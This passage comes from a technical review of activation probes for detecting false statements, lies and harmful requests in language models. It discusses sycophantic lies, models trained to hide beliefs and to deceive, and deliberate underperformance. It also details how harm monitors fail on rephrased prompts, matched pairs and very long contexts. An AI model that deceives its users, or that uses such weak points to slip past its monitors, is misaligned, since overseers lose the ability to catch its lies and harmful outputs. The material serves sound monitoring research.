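where **μ** is the mean activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction **t**_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P does so in affirmative statements and points the other way in negated ones. Both vectors come from a least-squares fit to labelled activations.

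The equation implies a simple condition for transfer. The difference between the means of true and false statements is 2(**t**_G + **t**_P) for affirmative statements and 2(**t**_G − **t**_P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore has the direction **t**_G + **t**_P, up to scale. Its separation of the negated statements is

(**t**_G + **t**_P) · 2(**t**_G − **t**_P) = 2(‖**t**_G‖² − ‖**t**_P‖²)

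The cross terms cancel, so only the lengths of the two vectors matter. If **t**_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements better than chance. If the lengths are equal, it does no better than chance, and if **t**_P is longer, it tends to rank false ones above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes **t**_P from the average difference and leaves **t**_G.

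Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart, and tested them on topics left out of the fit. Along the general direction, **t**_G, AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along **t**_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements with "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models. A classifier based on the two directions was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

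### The balance between the two directions changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues reported this analysis for a single layer, and Poulis and colleagues repeated it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe at each layer on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

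Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 38% for **t**_P and 10% for **t**_G. At layer 12, each had about 33%. By layer 16, **t**_G had the larger share and **t**_P's share was shrinking.

These shares fit the condition derived above. Suppose they are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, and the vectors are perpendicular. Then the gap between true and false negated statements at layer 7 is −58% of the gap for affirmative statements, since (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58. If the affirmative classes are five standard deviations apart, the AUROC on negated statements is about 0.02. The gap is zero at layer 12 and positive at layer 16. The calculation is only approximate, because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression rather than a difference of means, but it correctly predicts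 that the probe's ranking of negated statements is first reversed, then at chance, then recovers in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional pattern belongs to a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. This limits the claim of Bürger and colleagues but is not evidence against a general direction for simple facts, since **t**_G becomes the stronger of the two directions in later layers. It also suggests including a few negated statements when testing which layer to use, because affirmative statements alone would give near-perfect scores at both layer 7 and layer 16.

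The pattern does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their classifiers failed in the last eight layers of a 60-layer model, well past the stage where negation stopped causing problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Their model was older, their classifiers were non-linear and their sentences were less uniform, and any of these differences could be responsible.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

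The general direction in later layers works well for simple facts, but less well when the model must calculate something to judge a statement. Poulis and colleagues created harder statements from the same facts about cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the simple city statements did much worse on these.

Training a probe on a version with only two cities did not help. The probe was almost perfect on that task but had an AUROC of 0.57 with five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task. The five-city activations therefore contained information that the two-city probe missed. Poulis and colleagues found that performance starts to drop with lists of three cities. They suggest that with two cities the model can check each one separately and does not have to count.

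Probes showed a similar limit on arithmetic. Those trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The drop may come partly from the models, since a probe cannot read an answer that the model has not computed, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve these sums. The harder statements are also longer, so length may have contributed.

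However, a probe trained on one-operation sums at layer 25 did transfer to facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, their negations and their combinations with "and". A sum and a statement about a city share almost no surface features, so this is good evidence that correct sums and true facts share a direction in that layer.

Instructions in the prompt can also change which direction separates true statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts, the probes trained on the two versions were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary cosine can exaggerate such differences, as the previous section explained, but AUROC also dropped sharply at some layers when they tested probes trained on plain statements on city statements that included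 the question.

The same instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on one-operation sums went from 0.96 to 1.0, and those trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly without instructions, reached 0.96. Replacing the question with an irrelevant sentence, "Green table running bright.", did not produce this improvement. When the prompt kept the question but left out the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to the plain-text ones. This may be because the model computes its answer at the token after "Answer", so a probe there may detect the answer the model is about to give rather than a property of the statement. The improvement also varied between model families. In the Gemma models it was clearer for transfer from counting to simple facts.

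### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and used five types of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference from two premises
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
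- ethical, meaning a judgement of whether a described action is wrong

Ying and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and took the ethical examples from an existing dataset. They had Gemini make statements false in several ways, including adding "not", changing a number and substituting a wrong name, so that no single cue would mark a statement as false.

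Probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These results may slightly overstate how well the probes generalise, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method based on performance across these same types. The four generated datasets also came from one model with similar prompts, so they may share artefacts that the probes could use in addition to truth.

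Ying and colleagues then built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, and asked them again with a short biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the response a lie. The honest control used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe could not separate lies from honest responses by detecting agreement.

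Probes trained on the five truth types barely beat chance on these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the sycophancy dataset itself scored above 0.95 on new examples from it, so the activations did differ between the two kinds of response.

However, a model can change its answer without lying. The user in these prompts claims expertise, for instance as a Stanford physics professor who has considered the question carefully, and a model that was unsure might reasonably treat this as evidence. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it had been confident. Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly and found much the same result. This excludes cases where the user corrected a mistake, but not cases where the model came to believe the user's wrong answer. In those cases, a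 probe that reads the model's beliefs would be right not to flag the response.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) addressed the uncertainty about what a model believes by using 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to other tasks. Activation-based detectors improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. Probes therefore fail on lies other than sycophancy, and uncertainty about the model's beliefs can't explain every failure. A detector that used the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 82%, although Cooney notes that the verification method favoured beliefs visible in that reasoning.

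Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat appeared only with the stronger penalty.

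Ying and colleagues suggest that the later training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of untruth in the model's activations, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison supports the first claim better than the second. Chat models are trained on human preferences, which may reward agreement, and that training could change both the activations and the behaviour without one causing the other.

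### When the label no longer means "false"

In the second dataset of lies, Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies and false statements as honest. They took the statements from Azaria and Mitchell and placed an instruction before them: "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Given this instruction, the user expects false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie because it goes against that expectation.

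This is a concept shift, in the first section's terms, because a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is still literally true but gets the opposite label. A probe that detected only literal truth would rank every example in reverse and have an AUROC close to 0, so a low AUROC does not necessarily mean that the probe has failed to detect truth. A probe that detected whether a statement meets the user's expectation would score close to 1, because in the ordinary datasets the user expects the truth.

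| What the probe detects | Trained on the five types, tested on the inverted set | Trained on the inverted set, tested on the five types |
|---|---|---|
| Literal truth | near 0 | near 0 |
| Agreement with the user's expectation | near 1 | near 1 |
| Result from Ying and colleagues | about 0.55 | about 0.28 |

The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe trained on the inverted set partly followed literal truth. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.72 for telling true statements from false ones. The score of 0.55 for transfer the other way fits neither simple explanation. The instruction to pretend may change the activations so much that the direction learned from ordinary statements no longer separates true from false, or the probes may follow a mixture of truth and expectation that cancels out. Testing the same probes against the literal labels would not settle this, because it would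 only turn 0.55 into 0.45. Training a new probe on literal truth under the instruction would show whether the activations still contain that information.

The choice of label is also debatable. A person who plays a liar and says something true has broken the rules of the game but has hardly lied. A developer who wants to catch false claims would want the literal label, while one who wants to catch a model working against its user might want the inverted label.

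von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied role-play with responses that the models wrote themselves. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and had people review them. Then they tested eight probes from earlier work. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. With a single character, the prompt is the same for both kinds of answer, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the prompt. Bürger is one of the study's authors, and it concludes that current lie-detection probes are far from reliable, a much more cautious view than that of *Truth is Universal* two years earlier.

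Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can also reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect detector of false statements would not flag these.

### One notion of truth or several

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions of different generality coexist, some working for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds and some for only one. Other researchers take failed transfers as evidence that models have several distinct notions of truth, but Ying and colleagues argue that a failed transfer shows only that training on one dataset did not find a general direction. The two-direction equation supports this. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions of a probe trained on affirmative statements reverse on negated ones, even though a general direction already accounts for part of the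 variation.

Their main evidence is the probe from the previous section that was trained jointly on ten datasets: the five truth types, the two sets of lies and three existing benchmarks in which a model trades on inside information, deliberately underperforms or plays a deceptive role. On held-out examples, this probe did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. One direction can therefore classify all ten, but this does not prove that they share a representation of truth.

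An invented example shows why. Suppose that each of ten datasets has its own truth direction, that the ten directions are perpendicular, and that the activations have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. In each dataset, the class means are a distance *s* apart along its own direction. A probe trained on one dataset is useless on the others, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now add the ten difference vectors together. The sum has length *s*√10, and its product with each of the ten vectors is *s*². Dividing the product by the length gives a separation of *s*/√10 standard deviations in every dataset, so the AUROC is

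Φ( *s* / √20 )

With *s* = 10, the joint probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on all ten datasets, although the datasets share no direction. With *s* = 5, it still reaches 0.87. A space of 8,192 dimensions has plenty of room for ten separate directions and their sum.

The joint direction also can't represent literal truth alone, because it has to score true statements lower than false ones under the instruction to pretend, and higher in the ordinary datasets. A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a component that depends on the combination of truth and instruction, much as **t**_P depends on the combination of truth and negation. One could describe this component as honesty in context, but it could also be specific to this dataset.

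A stricter test would train on nine datasets and test on the tenth. A sum of nine unrelated directions would perform at chance on the tenth, while a general direction would still work. The good transfer among the five truth types and from arithmetic to facts is this stronger kind of evidence, because the probes had no training examples from the type they were tested on. For sycophancy and the inverted set, the evidence for a shared direction comes mainly from joint training and is much weaker.

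Ying and colleagues tried to separate the general and specific directions by removing them step by step. They trained a probe on all ten datasets and then removed its direction **w** from every activation **x**, replacing **x** with **x** − (**x**·**w**)**w**, where **w** has length 1. A new probe trained on the result has to use a direction perpendicular to **w**. The first direction found in this way was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading, and the next few also worked across the datasets. A probe therefore doesn't need to find one particular direction to work on all ten datasets.

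They removed several of these directions, along with others shared by groups of datasets, and then trained probes on each dataset separately. Most of these probes remained accurate on their own dataset but fell close to chance on the others. So some information is specific to one dataset, but the procedure can't show whether it concerns a special kind of truth or a surface cue in how the dataset was written.

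A second method removed all linear information about one truth type while changing the activations as little as possible. This would make the other types undetectable too if all types shared one direction, and would leave transfer among them unchanged if each type had its own. The result fell between these two cases. Probes trained on the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred to only some of the types they had transferred to before. This is the study's best evidence for directions shared by some truth types but not all, although shared artefacts in the generated statements could produce a similar pattern.

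The last experiment tested whether the model uses these directions. Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed factual questions, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong one. The directions specific to one dataset raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and most of the specific directions came from datasets of factual statements, which resemble the test questions. Still, Ying and colleagues consider it possible that the model uses only the specific directions and that the general direction is just their sum. If so, a monitor built on the general direction could detect the kinds of untruth in its training data, but there would be no reason to expect it to detect a new kind.

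## Changing the harmless examples: probes for harmful requests

In research on truthfulness, changing a word can turn a true statement into a false one. Harmful requests rarely have such a close harmless counterpart, so researchers usually take the harmful examples from one benchmark and the harmless ones from another. Most of the harmless examples are then easy negatives, which differ from the harmful ones in topic and wording as well as in harm. Hard negatives are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in topic and wording, as when a security analyst asks about the same malware as a criminal. A probe trained on easy negatives can score almost perfectly when tested on easy negatives but do worse on hard ones.

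### Cues from combining two benchmarks

Researchers often combine AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that final punctuation alone separates samples from the two with an AUROC above 0.99, because nearly every prompt in one set ends in a full stop and almost none in the other does. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before analysing any activations. Without this step, a probe could score almost perfectly by detecting full stops.

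Differences in vocabulary are harder to remove. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Dominik Schwarz also stripped the punctuation and then trained two text-only classifiers on 100 prompts from each set. The classifier that used words and word pairs separated new AdvBench prompts from harmless prompts containing alarming words with an AUROC of 0.976. The one that used strings of three to five characters reached 0.987.

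Two benchmarks can also differ in length and phrasing. Some researchers take their harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions, which consists of questions. If their harmless examples come from Alpaca, where most prompts are instructions, grammatical form predicts the label well.

### Low accuracy on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how probes trained on such combinations perform on other datasets. They used the last token's activation in the last layer and trained a support vector machine, which is a maximum-margin classifier. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was above 98% for all seven models. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was:

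| Harmful training set | Held-out source prompts | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

These results led Wang and colleagues to suspect that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. But HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is just recall at a threshold fitted to other data. A probe with 7.5% recall is useless as a monitor at that threshold, but it may still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

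The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 7.5% of the harmful HarmBench prompts and 5.8% of the harmless Dolly prompts, so it barely distinguished the two sets at this threshold. The flagged harmless prompts score higher than the unflagged harmful ones, so the AUROC is at most 1 − 0.058 × 0.925 = 0.95. The flagged harmful prompts also score higher than the unflagged harmless ones, so the AUROC is at least 0.075 × 0.942 = 0.07. Wang and colleagues do not report the AUROC, and any value between these limits is possible, so we can't tell from their table whether the threshold is badly placed or the direction is wrong.

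### Testing whether the probes use surface cues

Wang and colleagues then compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which rely only on how often words and short phrases occur in each class. These classifiers reached 84 to 100% accuracy on held-out prompts, mostly above 95%, so surface cues are enough to separate the datasets. This does not show that the probes use these cues, because a probe that detected harm perfectly would also score close to 100%.

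Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its structure and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, was 99.5% accurate on the original prompts, but it still classified 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmful. A probe trained and tested in the same way on HarmBench misclassified 79.0% of the rewritten prompts.

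This is good evidence that a prompt does not need to be harmful to get a high score, but it does not show that the probe ignores harm. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a positive example with its concept reversed and its cue unchanged would nearly always stay above the threshold, even though the concept contributes to the score. The rewritten prompts may likewise have scored lower than the originals without crossing the threshold. An AUROC between the two sets would have shown whether they did. Some replacements may also have been odd rather than plainly harmless, since the instructions to GPT-4o gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money".

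To test the effect of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewritten prompts without changing their meaning. The share that the probe classified as harmless rose from 20.6% to 96.0% for AdvBench and from 21.0% to 98.0% for HarmBench. Phrasing therefore caused most of the false alarms. The experiment did not include paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. If the probe still flagged those, it would be responding to harm as well as phrasing, and if it missed them, it would depend mainly on phrasing.

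Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probes reacted to alarming words, using the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues wrote to resemble harmful requests. One example is "How to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these prompts as harmful. Wang and colleagues do not give separate figures for each model.

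Probing a different layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not solve the problem. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, recall on AdvBench was 23.3% at the first layer, 31.7% at a middle layer and 41.7% at the last. But when Wang and colleagues asked the model directly whether each prompt was harmful, it answered correctly for 99.8% of AdvBench, 99.5% of HarmBench and every prompt in Alpaca and Dolly. The model can therefore distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in these datasets, without labelled examples from which to learn the datasets' cues. However, asking about harm may change what the model computes, so its correct answers do not prove that its activations contain the same information when it processes the request alone.

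### Good ranking across harmful benchmarks

Llorente-Saguer measured ranking and obtained much better results. The training set consisted of 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca, with final punctuation removed. For each dimension of the activation, Llorente-Saguer took the highest value over all tokens in the prompt. The probe's direction started from the difference of means, and an optimiser then adjusted it to increase the average of σ(**w**·(**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)) over all pairs of a harmful prompt *i* and a harmless prompt *j*. This average is a smooth approximation of the AUROC. Across 12 models with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, the mean AUROC on each combination was:

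| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench were not in the training data, so the probes still ranked prompts well when the harmful benchmark changed. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' low recall, because recall depends on a threshold and their training data, models and pooling were different. Across all test prompts, Llorente-Saguer's probes had a mean AUROC of 0.982 but detected only 80% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Plain difference-of-means probes had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.975 but detected 71% at the same false-positive rate.

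The XSTest column is surprising because XSTest is meant to supply hard negatives, yet these probes separated it from harmful prompts slightly better than they separated Alpaca. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80% of the same prompts as harmful. Grammatical form may explain part of the difference, because most XSTest prompts are questions and AdvBench consists of instructions. A probe trained on AdvBench could give XSTest prompts low scores just because they are questions, which a probe trained on harmful questions could not do. Neither study tested this, and Wang and colleagues do not specify the training set for their XSTest result. In any case, a low false-positive rate on XSTest does not show that a probe can handle hard negatives in general.

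Llorente-Saguer also found that the direction depends on how the experimenter extracts the activations. In four chat models, the direction found by taking the maximum over tokens was about 73° from the one found at the last token before the model's reply. Both worked well, and removing the last-token direction from the activations changed the AUROC of the maximum-based probes by at most 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the extraction method rather than a unique feature that the model uses to recognise harm.

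The position matters partly because the last token before the reply also carries information about whether the model will refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) studied this with Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts. Latent Guard's original training set contains only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so refusal coincides with the harmful label. The paper tested whether the monitor's score separated the harmful prompts a model refused from those it answered, comparing only prompts that other models refused equally often. The median AUROC was 0.59 at the end of the user's request and 0.76 at the last token before the reply. A monitor at the later position will therefore tend to miss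 harmful requests that the model is willing to answer, which developers most need it to catch.

However, probes can detect harmful requests without relying on refusal. Llorente-Saguer also probed models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, using activations from the tokens of the request. The AUROC differed from that of the unmodified chat models by at most 0.007.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

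Changing the harmful benchmark tests whether a probe recognises other harmful requests, but the harmless prompts may still be easy to distinguish from harmful ones. Schwarz made this harder with 450 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have similar phrasing, but one is for help with a harmful action and the other is for help with legitimate work. For example, a pair could contrast deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

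The probes were difference-of-means probes adapted from Llorente-Saguer's method, trained on 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs. On the main test set of 70 pairs, the results were:

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
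|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The probes flagged nearly every harmful request and most of the harmless ones, but at the same thresholds they flagged at most 3 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts. In every model, the middle 80% of scores for the harmless requests in the pairs was entirely above the middle 80% for XSTest. The Llama and smaller Qwen models had been modified to refuse less, but the unmodified models had the same problem. AUROC also fell by 0.165 to 0.344 on the other 380 pairs.

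In 83 to 93% of the main pairs, the harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner. The probes therefore detect some difference between the two, but the topic can affect the score more than the requested action does. An invented example shows why this defeats a common threshold:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Fraud | 6 | 5 |
| Lock-picking | 3 | 2 |

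Every harmful request scores 1 point higher than its partner, so all three pairs are in the right order. But the harmless malware request scores higher than the harmful requests about fraud and lock-picking. Across all 9 combinations of a harmful and a harmless request, the harmful one scores higher in only 6, giving an AUROC of 0.67. A threshold of 2.5 catches every harmful request but also flags two of the three harmless ones, while a threshold of 8.5 flags no harmless requests but misses two of the three harmful ones. No threshold brings the average of the two error rates below one third. A monitor could use the order within a pair only if it received both requests, but a real user sends just one.

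Comparing the two rankings gives a rough estimate of how much the topic matters. Suppose that each score is the sum of a component that both requests in a pair share, a separate random component for each request, and a fixed bonus for harmful requests. The shared component cancels when a request is compared with its partner, but not when it is compared with requests from other pairs. If both components are normally distributed, the shared one accounts for this fraction of the variance within each class:

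1 − (Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(pair ranking))²

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function Φ, and pair ranking is the share of pairs ordered correctly. The fraction is 1 − (0.527 / 0.950)² = 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The shared component is probably narrower than a broad subject area. When Schwarz randomly swapped the harmless partners within each broad category, pair ranking for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83% to 71%, about the same as the AUROC.

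Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left error rates of 23 to 33%. Training the probes by logistic regression improved the ranking, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89, but shifted the errors from harmless requests to harmful ones. At thresholds chosen by the same rule, these probes flagged 1 to 7% of the harmless requests and missed 33 to 57% of the harmful ones.

Disputed labels do not explain the failure. A language model that judged each request separately agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels, and excluding the pairs where it disagreed changed the AUROCs by at most 0.023. However, the same model judged the phrasing similar in only 72% of pairs, so the matching was less exact than intended.

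### Separating the data from the activations

Probes trained on the matched pairs did far better. Schwarz trained several kinds of classifier on part of the 70 pairs for three of the models, and they reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the held-out pairs. Without further training, they scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of request, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did not use it well. The extraction method may explain part of the improvement, since the new probes used the last token of the request and, in all three models, a different layer.

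But the new probes may not be detecting harm either. A classifier trained only on the words in the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.955, and adding predictions from the activations to text-based ones gave no measurable improvement. Legitimate requests may tend to contain certain words, such as those about analysis or defence, and a probe could rely on these instead of detecting the user's intent.

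Results from text-only classifiers, which use no activations, suggest that the training data was a major cause of the original failure. The two that Schwarz trained on AdvBench and Alpaca scored 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, barely above chance. Their scores fell by more than 0.42, compared with 0.139 to 0.297 for the activation probes. A probe can separate AdvBench from Alpaca by detecting dangerous subjects, because the task never requires it to distinguish a harmful action from legitimate work on the same topic.

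A broader training set seems to help. Schwarz fitted a different probe, a form of linear discriminant analysis, to 3,008 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none of them from the matched pairs. It reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same 43 categories, it caught 94 to 97% of the harmful requests in those pairs and flagged 16 to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other pairs, it caught 81 to 91% and flagged 5 to 14%. Schwarz also changed the fitting method, pooling and prompt format, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

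Mishra and colleagues trained probes for 15 models on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and the harmless prompts included hard negatives from benchmarks designed to catch unnecessary refusals. The test set contained 2,248 prompts whose wording suggested the wrong class, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification. Linear probes on activations at the end of the request had a median AUROC of 0.809. Logistic regression on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text model), trained on the same examples, reached 0.794, and a word-based classifier reached 0.75. On this test as a whole, the models' activations therefore added little to what a separate text model could provide.

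The activations had a clear advantage over sentence embeddings on one kind of hard negative. Mishra and colleagues changed one or two words in each of 236 Alpaca instructions to make them sound violent or criminal. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many of these harmless prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, the probes caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models refused. A small neural network trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples caught only 3 points more.

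The improvement did not extend to every kind of harmless prompt. At the same threshold, the linear probes flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards), while the models refused only 4% of them. The hard negatives in training were mostly prompts that sounded alarming, like the 236 altered instructions, so the probes had learned not to flag prompts just for alarming words, but they still flagged the elaborate framing of a jailbreak.

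## Changing the style, length and setting: from training examples to use

A request for working malware is just as harmful at the end of a million-token prompt, or in the tenth message of a conversation, as it is on its own. These changes in length and setting alter the activations but not the concept, topic or language. They are constantly present when probes are used as monitors, because developers mostly train probes on short, uniform texts. Changes in length are the easiest to understand, since much of the failure they cause follows from the arithmetic of pooling.

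### How pooling fails on long text

Suppose a probe gives each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request a score of 10 and every other token a score of −2, and flags a prompt when the pooled score is above 0. With mean pooling, a prompt of n tokens scores

−2 + 12 × 20/n

This is 4 for a 40-token prompt, 0 for a 120-token prompt and −1.9997 for a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −2 for a harmless prompt.

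Attention pooling postpones the problem. Suppose training has given each request token e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of any other token. The request's share of the total weight is then

20 × 403 / (20 × 403 + n − 20)

The request's share of the weight is 99.8% in a 40-token prompt and 0.9% in a 900,000-token one. The pooled score is −2 + 12 × share, so it drops below 0 when the share falls under one sixth, at about 40,000 tokens. A weight ratio of about 9,000 would keep the score above 0 at 900,000 tokens. But training on short prompts would hardly raise the ratio, because the request already has nearly all the weight in them.

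With maximum pooling, the request scores 10 at any length, but every additional harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probe flags a harmless prompt of n tokens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ. That is 0.04% at 40 tokens and 99.99% at 900,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so real false-alarm rates rise more slowly, but a threshold that gives few false alarms on short prompts can still give too many on long ones to be useful.

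A compromise is to average the scores within a short window, slide the window along the text and keep the highest average. With a window of ten equally weighted tokens, a stray token that scores 10 among neighbours at −2 gives an average of −0.8, which is below the threshold. A 20-token request fills the whole window and still scores 10, however much text surrounds it.

### Google's probes on long prompts and conversations

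Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short attack requests, ordinary short prompts and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They also included synthetic conversations, some harmless and some that escalate into an attack over several turns. The training and validation data contained no long prompts.

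For the long-prompt test, the researchers surrounded short requests with code from software repositories. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. For each probe design, they trained probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

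| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
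| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The mean and attention probes fail on long text by missing attacks, as the arithmetic predicts. In Kramár and colleagues' figures, the attention probe misses 88% of attacks in long contexts and raises no false alarms, although they describe it as "overtriggering" there.

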